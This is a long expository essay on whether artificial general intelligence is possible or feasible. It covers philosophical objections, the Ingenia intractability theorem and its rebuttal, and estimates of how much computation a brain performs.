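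Simulating a brain in full physical detail could take an enormous amount of memory. To describe the quantum state of n particles that each have two possible states, a conventional computer has to store up to 2ⁿ numbers. That is 1,024 numbers for 10 particles and about 10⁹⁰ for 300, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Landgrebe and Smith put the number of interacting particles in a brain at roughly 10²⁶. Deutsch's universal computer was a quantum computer, which would hold such states directly. Most neuroscientists expect that a simulation could ignore nearly all of this detail and work with voltages and chemical concentrations, but nobody knows exactly how much it could leave out. The amount of memory needed doesn't affect whether a simulation is possible in principle.

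In 1989 mathematicians proved that a big enough neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, then some network can approximate it. But as Landgrebe and Smith observe, the theorem does not guarantee that training would find that network.

### Whether the brain computes

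The idea that brains compute took mathematical form in 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts designed a model nerve cell. In Bishop's version, the cell takes inputs that are either 1 (on) or 0 (off), multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and fires if the total is zero or more. The units of today's neural networks compute the same kind of weighted sum.

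Positive weights stand for connections that excite the cell and negative ones for connections that inhibit it. The right numbers turn the cell into a piece of logic:

- with two weights of 1 and b = −2, it fires only if both inputs are on (AND);
- with two weights of 1 and b = −1, it fires if at least one input is on (OR);
- with a single weight of −1 and b = 0, it fires only if its input is off (NOT).

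Cells like these can be combined. If another cell with b = −1 receives the OR cell's output with weight 1 and the AND cell's output with weight −1, it fires when exactly one of the two original inputs is on. McCulloch and Pitts proved that suitable networks can evaluate any finite logical expression.

So parts that work roughly like nerve cells are enough for computation, but it doesn't follow that computation makes a brain intelligent. Real nerve cells also respond to hormones and to the precise timing of signals, and the model leaves out both.

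*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes strong computationalism, in which the mind is a computational system, from weak computationalism, in which an adequate scientific theory of the mind has to be computational even if minds are not literally computers. Anyone who hopes to get a mind by running the right program needs the strong version to be true. But the success of computational models mainly supports the weak one, because a model can predict how something behaves without showing that the thing itself computes, as weather models do with storms.

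In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff accepts computer models of the brain as legitimate science but sees no evidence in them that nervous systems compute. One of his examples is the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a formula that vision scientists use to model how the eye and brain pick out edges. The formula assumes infinitely precise numbers and a curve that never ends, and no nervous system has either. This example proves less than he wants, because a laptop can only approximate the formula too, and he allows that laptops may compute. But his general point still holds, that modeling a nervous system on a computer is not evidence that the nervous system computes. *The cognitive basis of computation* (2019) also finds no compelling evidence or argument that brains compute, though it acknowledges that most cognitive scientists assume they do.

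Cognitive scientists have a good reason to assume computationalism. Van Rooij and colleagues explain that it forces researchers to state a theory of a mental ability exactly, which lets them prove things about it, such as whether any brain could carry it out in a realistic time. This usefulness can justify keeping computationalism as a working assumption. But cognitive scientists assumed it in order to study the mind, so nobody can present it as a finding that machines can think.

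### Whether the material matters

Multiple realisability, which van Rooij and colleagues illustrate with sorting, plays a similar role. To put 3, 1, 2 in order, bubble sort swaps neighbours that are the wrong way round, giving 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. It starts with 3, puts 1 before it, and then puts 2 between them. A chip, a system of water pipes or a group of people can follow either method.

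Multiple realisability is a fact for sorting but an extrapolation for general intelligence, because nobody can specify the function a brain carries out as one can specify "put these numbers in order". Hilary Putnam, the philosopher who made the idea famous in the 1960s, used the example of pain, which an octopus might feel with a nervous system very unlike ours. Animals provide some evidence, since crows solve problems about as well as some apes, although their brains lack the layered cortex of mammals. But crows, apes and octopuses all think with living nerve cells, so they cannot show that silicon would work too.

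Multiple realisability also poses a problem for the claim that AI already resembles the mind. If many methods and materials can produce the same behaviour, a machine that behaves like a person may work quite differently inside. For example, if twenty possible algorithms could each run on ten possible physical systems, there would be 200 candidate explanations of one observation.

### Simulating a mind and having one

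In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers (2011) separates two kinds of doubt about whether the right computation is enough for a mind. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose thought that computers could never match certain human abilities. John Searle objected that a computer could match them and still have no mind.

In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese sits alone with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, though he understands none of it. Since a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. His opponents usually reply that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese, just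 as an English speaker understands English though no single nerve cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not know what he was saying, and the dispute continues.

Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't bear on whether a machine could match human performance, because it assumes a system that already performs perfectly. Objections about consciousness don't bear on it either. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, finds that even the more careful recent forms of computationalism leave a gap between describing a computation and explaining conscious experience. That gap matters a great deal to anyone wondering how to treat an AI system or whether to upload themselves into one, but a machine that did every mental task as well as people do would be AGI even if it weren't conscious.

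A related objection seems to apply to performance as well. Stevan Harnad, in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), accepts that computers can model just about any physical system, but points out that a simulated furnace heats nothing, and he thinks cognition is like the furnace. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, gives a contrary example: a program that composes in the style of Bach is really writing music, not merely simulating it. Unlike heat, the products of mental work are mostly things a calculation can supply, such as proofs, plans and translations. Harnad may still be right that simulating feelings does not produce them.

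Bishop argued in 2020 that computers cannot understand anything and that this explains their mistakes. He added that engineers had made "almost no progress" on machines that seamlessly apply knowledge from one field to another. That claim is harder to defend now that a single language model can prove theorems and write software. Either such work does not require understanding, in which case the lack of it limits machines much less than Bishop thought, or the machines have some understanding.

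### Whether a brain is enough without a body

The philosopher Dreyfus attacked AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). An experienced driver sees when to brake without consulting rules, thanks to years of moving a body through a world in which things matter to her. Dreyfus argued that written rules could not replace this skill, because a programmer would need further rules for when to apply them, and so on without end. Researchers in embodied cognition have since developed this idea. Some of them, the enactivists, hold that thinking is something a whole organism does in dealing with its surroundings. If they are right, it is misleading to say that brains produce general intelligence.

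The argument survives this correction because bodies and surroundings are physical too, so a computer could in principle simulate them along with the brain, though this would take more computing power. Engineers could also give the machine a real body and let it learn like a child, as Turing suggested in 1950. Some evidence suggests that an adult mind can function with very little use of the body. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking his left eyelid after a stroke at 43 left him almost completely paralysed, although he had used a healthy body until then.

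Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, which ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Neural networks learn patterns from examples without anyone stating a rule, so his regress does not obviously apply to them. *Enactivism, Computation, and Autonomy* similarly calls the notion of computation that enactivists reject rather old-fashioned, and sees room to reconcile enactivism with the modern one. The remaining objection is that a system trained on text will lack abilities that people get from having bodies. This is a claim about performance, which engineers can test. If it is true, it weakens the scaling claim but does not make AGI impossible.

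### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued in 1989 that mathematicians can see truths that no computer could establish. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961. Both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, G would be false. So if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove G, and G is true because it states exactly that.

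The argument against machines continues as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can.
2. The machine works as a formal system, so it has its own sentence G, which it cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't. This applies to any machine, so no machine matches the mathematician.

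*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out the argument's assumptions, which are that the mathematician never accepts a false statement of the relevant kind, or is at least entitled to trust the system in question, and that she can follow the reasoning about it. The argument goes wrong in these assumptions. G is certain to be true only if the system is consistent, and nobody could tell whether a program as complicated as a human brain was consistent by looking through it. Experts misjudge far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege had almost finished publishing his foundations for arithmetic in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction. If the argument allows people to make mistakes, it must allow machines to make them too, and Gödel's theorem puts no such limit on a machine that is sometimes wrong. Rapaport notes that no proof that some part of thinking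 is uncomputable has won general acceptance. By contrast, everyone accepts Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use a physical process that computers cannot calculate, and he later looked for it in quantum effects inside microtubules, tiny protein tubes in cells. If he is right, the premise about simulating physical systems is false. No experiment has found such a process, and if one did, engineers could in principle build a machine that used it. AI's recent successes in mathematics suggest that a system can solve very hard mathematical problems without the process Penrose proposed. They don't refute him, because the argument from Gödel does not concern theorems that ordinary axioms can prove.

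### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Saba (2022), reviewing Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls theirs "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". They claim that AGI is mathematically impossible because computers can only run mathematical models, and no mathematical model can adequately capture a complex system like the one that produces human intelligence. A complex system in their sense has features such as parts that change their function, a constant supply of energy from outside, and chaos, which makes tiny differences grow into large ones.

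Their October 2026 restatement concentrates on another of these features, non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a huge crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If every player starts with $100, the typical player has 52 cents after 100 rounds, but the average is about $13,000 because a few players have won enormous amounts.

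A machine-learning system learns patterns from many cases and must then apply them to a single new one. The mathematical guarantees of machine learning hold only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that new situations in human life never do, because human life keeps changing.

This shows that success is not guaranteed, but not that it is impossible. People are not guaranteed to succeed either. Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, asks in what sense people cope with complex systems such as hurricanes and stock markets. If they cope by using rough approximations, machines could too. If rough approximations are not good enough, people do not cope either. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence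 is. But they are materialists, so their own view implies that a physical system can do this, and they need to explain why no engineered system could.

They predict that tests with truly new material will reveal the machines' limits. A month before they published this, Astra had played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than the typical human player. That result counts against their prediction but doesn't refute it, because they could reply that games, unlike life, have fixed rules.

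Landgrebe and Smith concede more to the physicalist argument than their language suggests. They claim that nobody can ever obtain a brain's equations and exact starting state, not that the brain would be uncomputable if someone had them. This is an argument against feasibility, at least by copying a brain, and not against possibility in principle. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict its changing environment. That is true, but people can't predict theirs either, and the simulation would only have to do as well as the person.

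Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, found the same weakness in the book. Landgrebe and Smith assert that no method of modelling complex systems could exist, but their evidence is that no known method works. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. They offer no proof like Turing's that no program can solve the halting problem, and appeal instead to physicists such as Richard Feynman who doubted that mathematics would ever advance so far.

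He also thinks they set the standard too high, because all thinking depends on partial models of the world, and a self-driving car has to be as safe as human drivers, not perfectly predictable. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist and give language models as an example, since these get syntax mostly right. They deny only that anyone could extend such models to everything the brain does. Engineers will have to find out by trying how far partial models can go.

 

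Simon distinguishes between copying one particular thing and making another thing of the same type. Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Building AGI is the second, easier kind of task, because the machine has to be generally intelligent but need not reproduce what any particular person would have said or done. So even if chaos makes an exact copy of someone's brain impossible, AGI could still be possible.

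### From "possible in principle" to "can be built"

None of these objections shows that AGI is impossible in principle. It is a much bigger step to say that people can build it, and van Rooij and colleagues think that their field took this step without noticing. They call the result "makeism" and divide it into three parts:

- (a) It is possible to build cognition in a computer.
- (b) Building it is sufficient for explaining it.
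- (c) Building it is necessary for explaining it.

By their account, every makeist believes (b), some also believe (c), and both beliefs presuppose (a). Only (a) bears on whether AGI is feasible, since (b) and (c) are about how to study the mind. Recent AI is a good reason to doubt (b), because engineers have trained many systems that work well but that they cannot explain.

Van Rooij and colleagues quote Herbert Simon as evidence that early researchers took (a) for granted. Simon announced in 1957 that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create", and he expected that "in a visible future" these machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He clearly did take (a) for granted, since he was talking about working machines and a timetable, and his evidence was a handful of programs that solved puzzles and proved simple theorems.

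Van Rooij and colleagues' other main evidence is a 1963 description of the field's working hypothesis by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman. The hypothesis was that human thinking is information processing, that science can explain it through observation, experiment and modelling, and that digital computers "can be programmed to carry out any and all of the information processes" explained in this way. Van Rooij and colleagues read this as a claim that thinking machines are practical. The passage is weaker evidence than Simon's boast because it puts explanation before programming and sets no date for either. Most AI companies now do the reverse, building systems before anyone can explain the abilities they want to reproduce.

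The step is plainer in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The proposal, quoted by Rapaport, conjectured that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. On that basis, the proposers expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer. Some psychologists objected early on. Ulric Neisser wrote in *Science* in 1963 that people who believe machines will think as humans do misunderstand human thought.

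The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading computationalist, answered arguments of this kind: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." A flying pig may break no law of physics, but no breeder knows how to produce one. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and claim to have a proof that (a) is false for any method that learns from human behaviour.

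## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

The proof comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. A method that tries every combination of n on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which grows exponentially. For n = 100, a computer that does a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

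NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems are intractable, but most computer scientists believe they are, because decades of work have not produced a polynomial-time method for any of them. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

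The usual way to show that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, which translates a problem that is already known to be hard into the new one. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, illustrate this with a child's colouring puzzle and a parent's timetable. The child has three crayons and must colour a map so that no two neighbouring areas match. Suppose that the parent has to fit four meetings into three time slots. She draws one area for each meeting, and gives two areas a common border if somebody has to attend both meetings. The hiring, budget and sales meetings all clash with one another, and the safety meeting clashes only with sales. The child colours hiring and safety pink, budget blue and sales yellow. The parent can now hold the pink meetings at nine, the blue one at ten and the yellow one at eleven.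 (Some sets of clashes do not fit on a flat map without extra areas, but the translation is still quick.)

If the child had a quick method for every map-colouring puzzle, the parent could use it to solve every timetable quickly. Scheduling is NP-hard, so map colouring must be NP-hard too. This result is about map colouring in general, and particular maps can still be easy, such as the one with four areas, which a child can finish in a minute.

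### The engineer's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, which determines how often each situation comes up and what people do in it. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to use these examples to find a program that behaves in a roughly human way. To state it exactly, they use the following quantities:

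- Each situation s is a string of n bits, so n measures how complex situations can be.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s.
- K is the maximum length of the program, which depends on how much memory Ingenia has.
- ε(n) and δ(n) are margins that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

Given K and a way of sampling from D, Ingenia must, with probability at least δ(n), find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that satisfies

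Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would be human-like. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like in each situation, a random guess is right half the time. With n = 100 and both margins equal to 1/n, the program has to be right 51% of the time, and Ingenia needs to find such a program in only one attempt out of 100.

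The bar is deliberately low, and Ingenia has other advantages that real engineers lack:

- The samples are random and unbiased.
- The data contain no noise or errors.
- Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- At least one program that meets the bar exists, because van Rooij's group assume for the sake of argument that thinking is computation.

Real developers train on text from the internet, much of it stripped of its context. Van Rooij's group therefore infer that the developers' task is at least as hard as Ingenia's, and so is intractable if Ingenia's is.

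### The proof, step by step

The hard problem in this reduction is Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved to be intractable in 2022. The solver gets a size limit k and a supply of examples, each consisting of an n-bit string x and a single bit y. The solver also has a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x every time.
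- **Chance:** no program of that length, however slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If c is ½ and n is 10,000, the advantage over guessing in the chance case is at most 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically nothing. The solver only has to decide which case holds. This can be difficult even though the two cases are so different, because a perfect program can be very hard to find, and until someone finds it the examples may look random. A well-encrypted message likewise looks random to anyone without the key.

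The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its examples to M, with each string x as a "situation" and each bit y as a "behaviour". Set K equal to k.
3. M produces a program. Test it on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
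5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good enough program exists, so each run of M has at least a δ(n) probability of finding one. If that probability is 1 in 100, the chance that at least one of 500 runs succeeds is more than 99%, and a million fresh examples are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is only guessing. In the chance case, no short program can beat guessing by a noticeable margin, so M cannot produce one.

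The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially, so M would provide a quick randomised method for solving Perfect-vs-Chance, and therefore every problem in NP. If no such method exists, as most computer scientists believe, then M does not exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

### Decoys and inevitability

They infer that every existing AI system has failed at Ingenia's task, since engineers built it in a realistic amount of time. They call such a system a "decoy" that will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. But a system can be wrong in that many situations and still be right in most of them. About 10³⁰ different situations can be described with 100 bits, so a system that was right in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁸.

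Van Rooij's group also make the stronger claim that existing systems do not meet even the theorem's low bar. This is hard to believe. Writing is human behaviour, and a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words predicts what people wrote far more often than chance. They cannot easily dismiss this example as too narrow, because they apply their argument to separate abilities such as language as well as to the whole mind. They also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. This may often be good advice, but as a general rule it would protect the theorem's supposed implications from any evidence against them.

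They argue that anyone who claims AGI is inevitable must at least have a tractable procedure that provably finds it. That requirement is too strong, because the child is bound to finish the map with four areas even though no one knows a quick method that works for every map. AGI also only has to match what people can do, not respond as they would. If developers reward a model for correct answers, it might get better at mathematics while behaving less like a human mathematician.

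They also don't think engineers could get around the theorem by building one ability at a time. If engineers could build and combine the parts quickly, they would have a quick method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out. But this argument assumes that the theorem applies to human cognition.

### Two meanings of D

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that it does not. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published the rebuttal in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. He says the mistake is in the step that gives M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues define D as the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce the task, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a fast program could generate.

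Suppose an engineer had a method that learned human behaviour very well and nothing else. It would do what Ingenia set out to do, but it might produce rubbish when given strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that van Rooij's group themselves describe as having "no special connection to human cognition". The method would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

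The appendix to the proof requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work with this requirement. But the task is then to learn any tractable pattern from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s to be infeasible.

To show that the proof must be flawed, he applies it to a different task: labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in 1,000 categories. Each photograph is a "situation" and its category is the "behaviour". The proof uses no facts about people, so every step still works. It would then show that no tractable method can learn to label the photographs even slightly better than chance, which is 0.1%. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that had the right category among its top five guesses more than 80% of the time.

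One could reply that they succeeded at an intractable task, so Guerzhoy offers the even simpler example of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proof would imply that this task is intractable too, although a program only has to average the brightness of the pixels.

The Ingenia Theorem is a worst-case result, meaning that every fast method fails on some distribution. Guerzhoy compares this with satisfiability (SAT), the problem of whether a set of switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule gives positions for some of the switches, and at least one of those switches must be in its given position. The problem is NP-hard if each rule names three switches, but easy if each names only two. With the rule "A on or B on", turning A off forces B on, which may force another switch, and a program can follow these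 chains quickly. So knowing that something is a SAT problem doesn't tell us whether it is hard. Human behaviour might likewise be easy or hard to learn, and nobody has proved which.

This also undermines the argument that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Perfect data and a low standard for success make it easier, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder. The theorem therefore does not establish a minimum difficulty for learning from people.

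### What a better proof would need

Learning is impossible without some assumption about which patterns are likely. Suppose each situation is described by 10 bits and the right behaviour is always "yes" or "no". There are 1,024 situations and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible patterns of answers. After a learner has seen the answers for 1,000 situations, 2²⁴ patterns, or about 17 million, still fit. For any situation it hasn't seen, the answer is "yes" in exactly half of these patterns. If every pattern is equally likely, no learner can do better than guessing on the unseen situations. The "No Free Lunch" theorems generalise this.

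Machine learning works in practice because the world is not like that, and because successful learners have a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The 2012 ImageNet network was convolutional, which means it applied the same small pattern detectors all over an image. Once such a network has learned to detect an ear in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. This bias suits photographs, but it would be much less useful if someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, even though the images would still contain just as much information.

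Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find a good inductive bias for AGI. But a proof that they can't would have to show that no suitable bias exists, and would need a precise mathematical description of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

A defender of the proof might look for unlearnable patterns in human behaviour, since people can follow algorithms that scramble information. Someone using a one-time pad, for example, combines a message with a secret string of random digits, and no one without the pad can predict the result. Guerzhoy rightly finds this failure uninteresting, because other people could not predict the result either. He also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is too small. If they use pen and paper, the training data may include their intermediate steps, which could make the algorithm easier to learn.

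Even a proof about human behaviour would not establish how much computation is needed to learn it, because NP-hardness concerns growth as n increases without limit and has no bearing on any particular n. A method that takes 2^(n/1,000) steps is exponential but needs only two steps when n is 1,000, while a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps needs an infeasible 10¹⁰⁰ when n is 10. People deal with situations of limited size, because they can see, hear and remember only so much. Van Rooij and colleagues believe that situations of human complexity are large enough to require an astronomical amount of computation, but their theorem does not establish how large n is or how much computation would be needed.

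They do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy, but they had already stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes very little, since a fast program can also generate gibberish that no person would produce.

Two of them, van Rooij and Guest, restated the result in 2026. Their draft of *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* said that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, and that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way. The published version repeats the claim about the sun but changes "cannot possibly" to "cannot realistically" and limits the second claim to behaviour across all domains. This is an improvement because it leaves room for machines that imitate people well on particular tasks. Neither version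 answers the objection that the theorem is not about human behaviour.

### How evolution could have produced minds

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) poses a dilemma for anyone who believes that human minds are purely physical and that producing a physical system with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Evolution produced such systems, so either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. One can defend the second option by pointing out that nobody would be around to discuss the event on planets where it didn't happen. Guerzhoy thinks it more sensible to doubt P ≠ NP.

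But a third possibility is that evolution faced an easy case of a problem that is intractable in general. Rich and colleagues, who include van Rooij and two others from the Ingenia paper, suggest something like this. They examine three theories of how people choose sensible actions so quickly. According to these theories, evolution has given us either a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, a large collection of specialised modules, or shortcuts that balance the quality of a decision against the effort of thinking about it.

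In each theory, thinking is fast because evolution has already done the difficult work. Using reductions like the one from timetables to maps, Rich and colleagues prove that finding a good enough mind of any of these kinds for an arbitrary environment is NP-hard. This holds even though evolution is random and has no goal, because mutation and selection amount to a randomised search, which is subject to the limits on randomised computation. A mind that finds the best action by checking every option would be easy to evolve, because a short program is enough, but it would be far too slow to use.

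Since minds did evolve, Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is somehow "friendly" and tends to present solvable tasks, though they admit that this is not yet an explanation. The idea is plausible, but AI engineers can make the same argument. If evolution happened to involve an easy case of an intractable problem, then human behaviour could be an easy case of AI-by-Learning.

Evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, though, and it had billions of years, so its success does not show that Ingenia could succeed in a few decades. Children are a closer comparison, because they learn to behave like humans in less than twenty years from a limited number of examples, helped by an inductive bias that evolution supplied. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and her colleagues grant, then a child's brain already does something like AI-by-Learning for human behaviour. Engineers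 may never find the same bias, but it is hard to argue that no method could work.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI overturned one of complexity theory's main assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method could solve 3-SAT, the switch problem with three switches per rule, without exponential growth in the number of steps. Computer scientists had long known methods that were better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations, but even the best took about 1.307ⁿ steps, which is still exponential. For 100 switches, that is some 400 billion steps instead of 10³⁰.

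OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves joined the team that checked the result, and that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another refutation a day later. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n. If it grew like √n, for example, 10,000 switches would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

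The new algorithms don't affect the Ingenia Theorem, because it assumes only that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time randomised method, which is a weaker assumption than ETH. A running time like 2^√n still grows faster than any polynomial, so these algorithms are compatible with that assumption, and P versus NP remains open.

But claims that learning a mind would take exponential time can no longer rely on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which computer scientists usually used to get there from P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP alone implies only that the number of steps needed to solve an NP-hard problem outgrows every polynomial. The function n^(log₂ n) outgrows every polynomial too, but for n = 1,000 it is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish 10³⁰ steps in about 30,000 years, long before the sun dies. Van Rooij and Guest would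 need a specific growth rate and a specific n to support their comparison, and the theorem provides neither.

The refutation disproves a famous hypothesis about how running time grows, but it does not make AGI any easier to build. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. No computer could store a problem that large, so the algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search on any problem that anyone will ever give it.

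Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no efficient method can learn every pattern a fast program could generate, assuming that some NP problems have no efficient randomised method. They did not prove that human behaviour is among the patterns these methods cannot learn, so whether AGI is feasible remains an open question in complexity theory. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

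## Estimates of AGI from the size and evolution of the brain

Nobody can work out from complexity theory how much computation a mind needs. Since the 1980s, forecasters have instead tried to estimate it from the brain and use the estimate to predict when AGI will arrive.

Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A computer's speed is given in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds does 10¹⁸ FLOP in total.

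### Scaling up the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists know roughly what it does. It picks out edges and movement and sends the results to the brain along a million nerve fibres. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that it handles about ten million-point images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer would need

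100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second

to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole of it.

The last step assumes that the brain does as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina, and nobody knows whether it does. The figure for the retina is doubtful too. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that some neural networks that predict the signals of retinal cells need 10⁷ FLOP/s or more per cell. For a million output cells, that would be 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. But predicting every signal a cell sends is harder than finding edges, and Carlsmith treats these models as weak evidence.

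In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected human-level AI by about 2010, when supercomputers would reach his estimate of the brain's computing power. Supercomputers reached it by then, but human-level AI did not follow. His predictions about hardware alone were more accurate. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) forecast that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s, and by 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

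### Copying a whole brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, considered the more literal approach of copying a brain in software in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. Software would trace every nerve cell and connection and infer how each one behaves. A computer would then run the resulting model. The approach is attractive because engineers could build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence.

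The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much of its detail matters. According to Carlsmith, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of how populations of cells behave, through 10¹⁸ for a network of individually firing cells and 10²⁵ for a model that includes the cells' chemistry, to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most people seemed to think the right level of detail would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The top of that range is ten million times the bottom, and the people polled were probably more optimistic about brain emulation than most neuroscientists.

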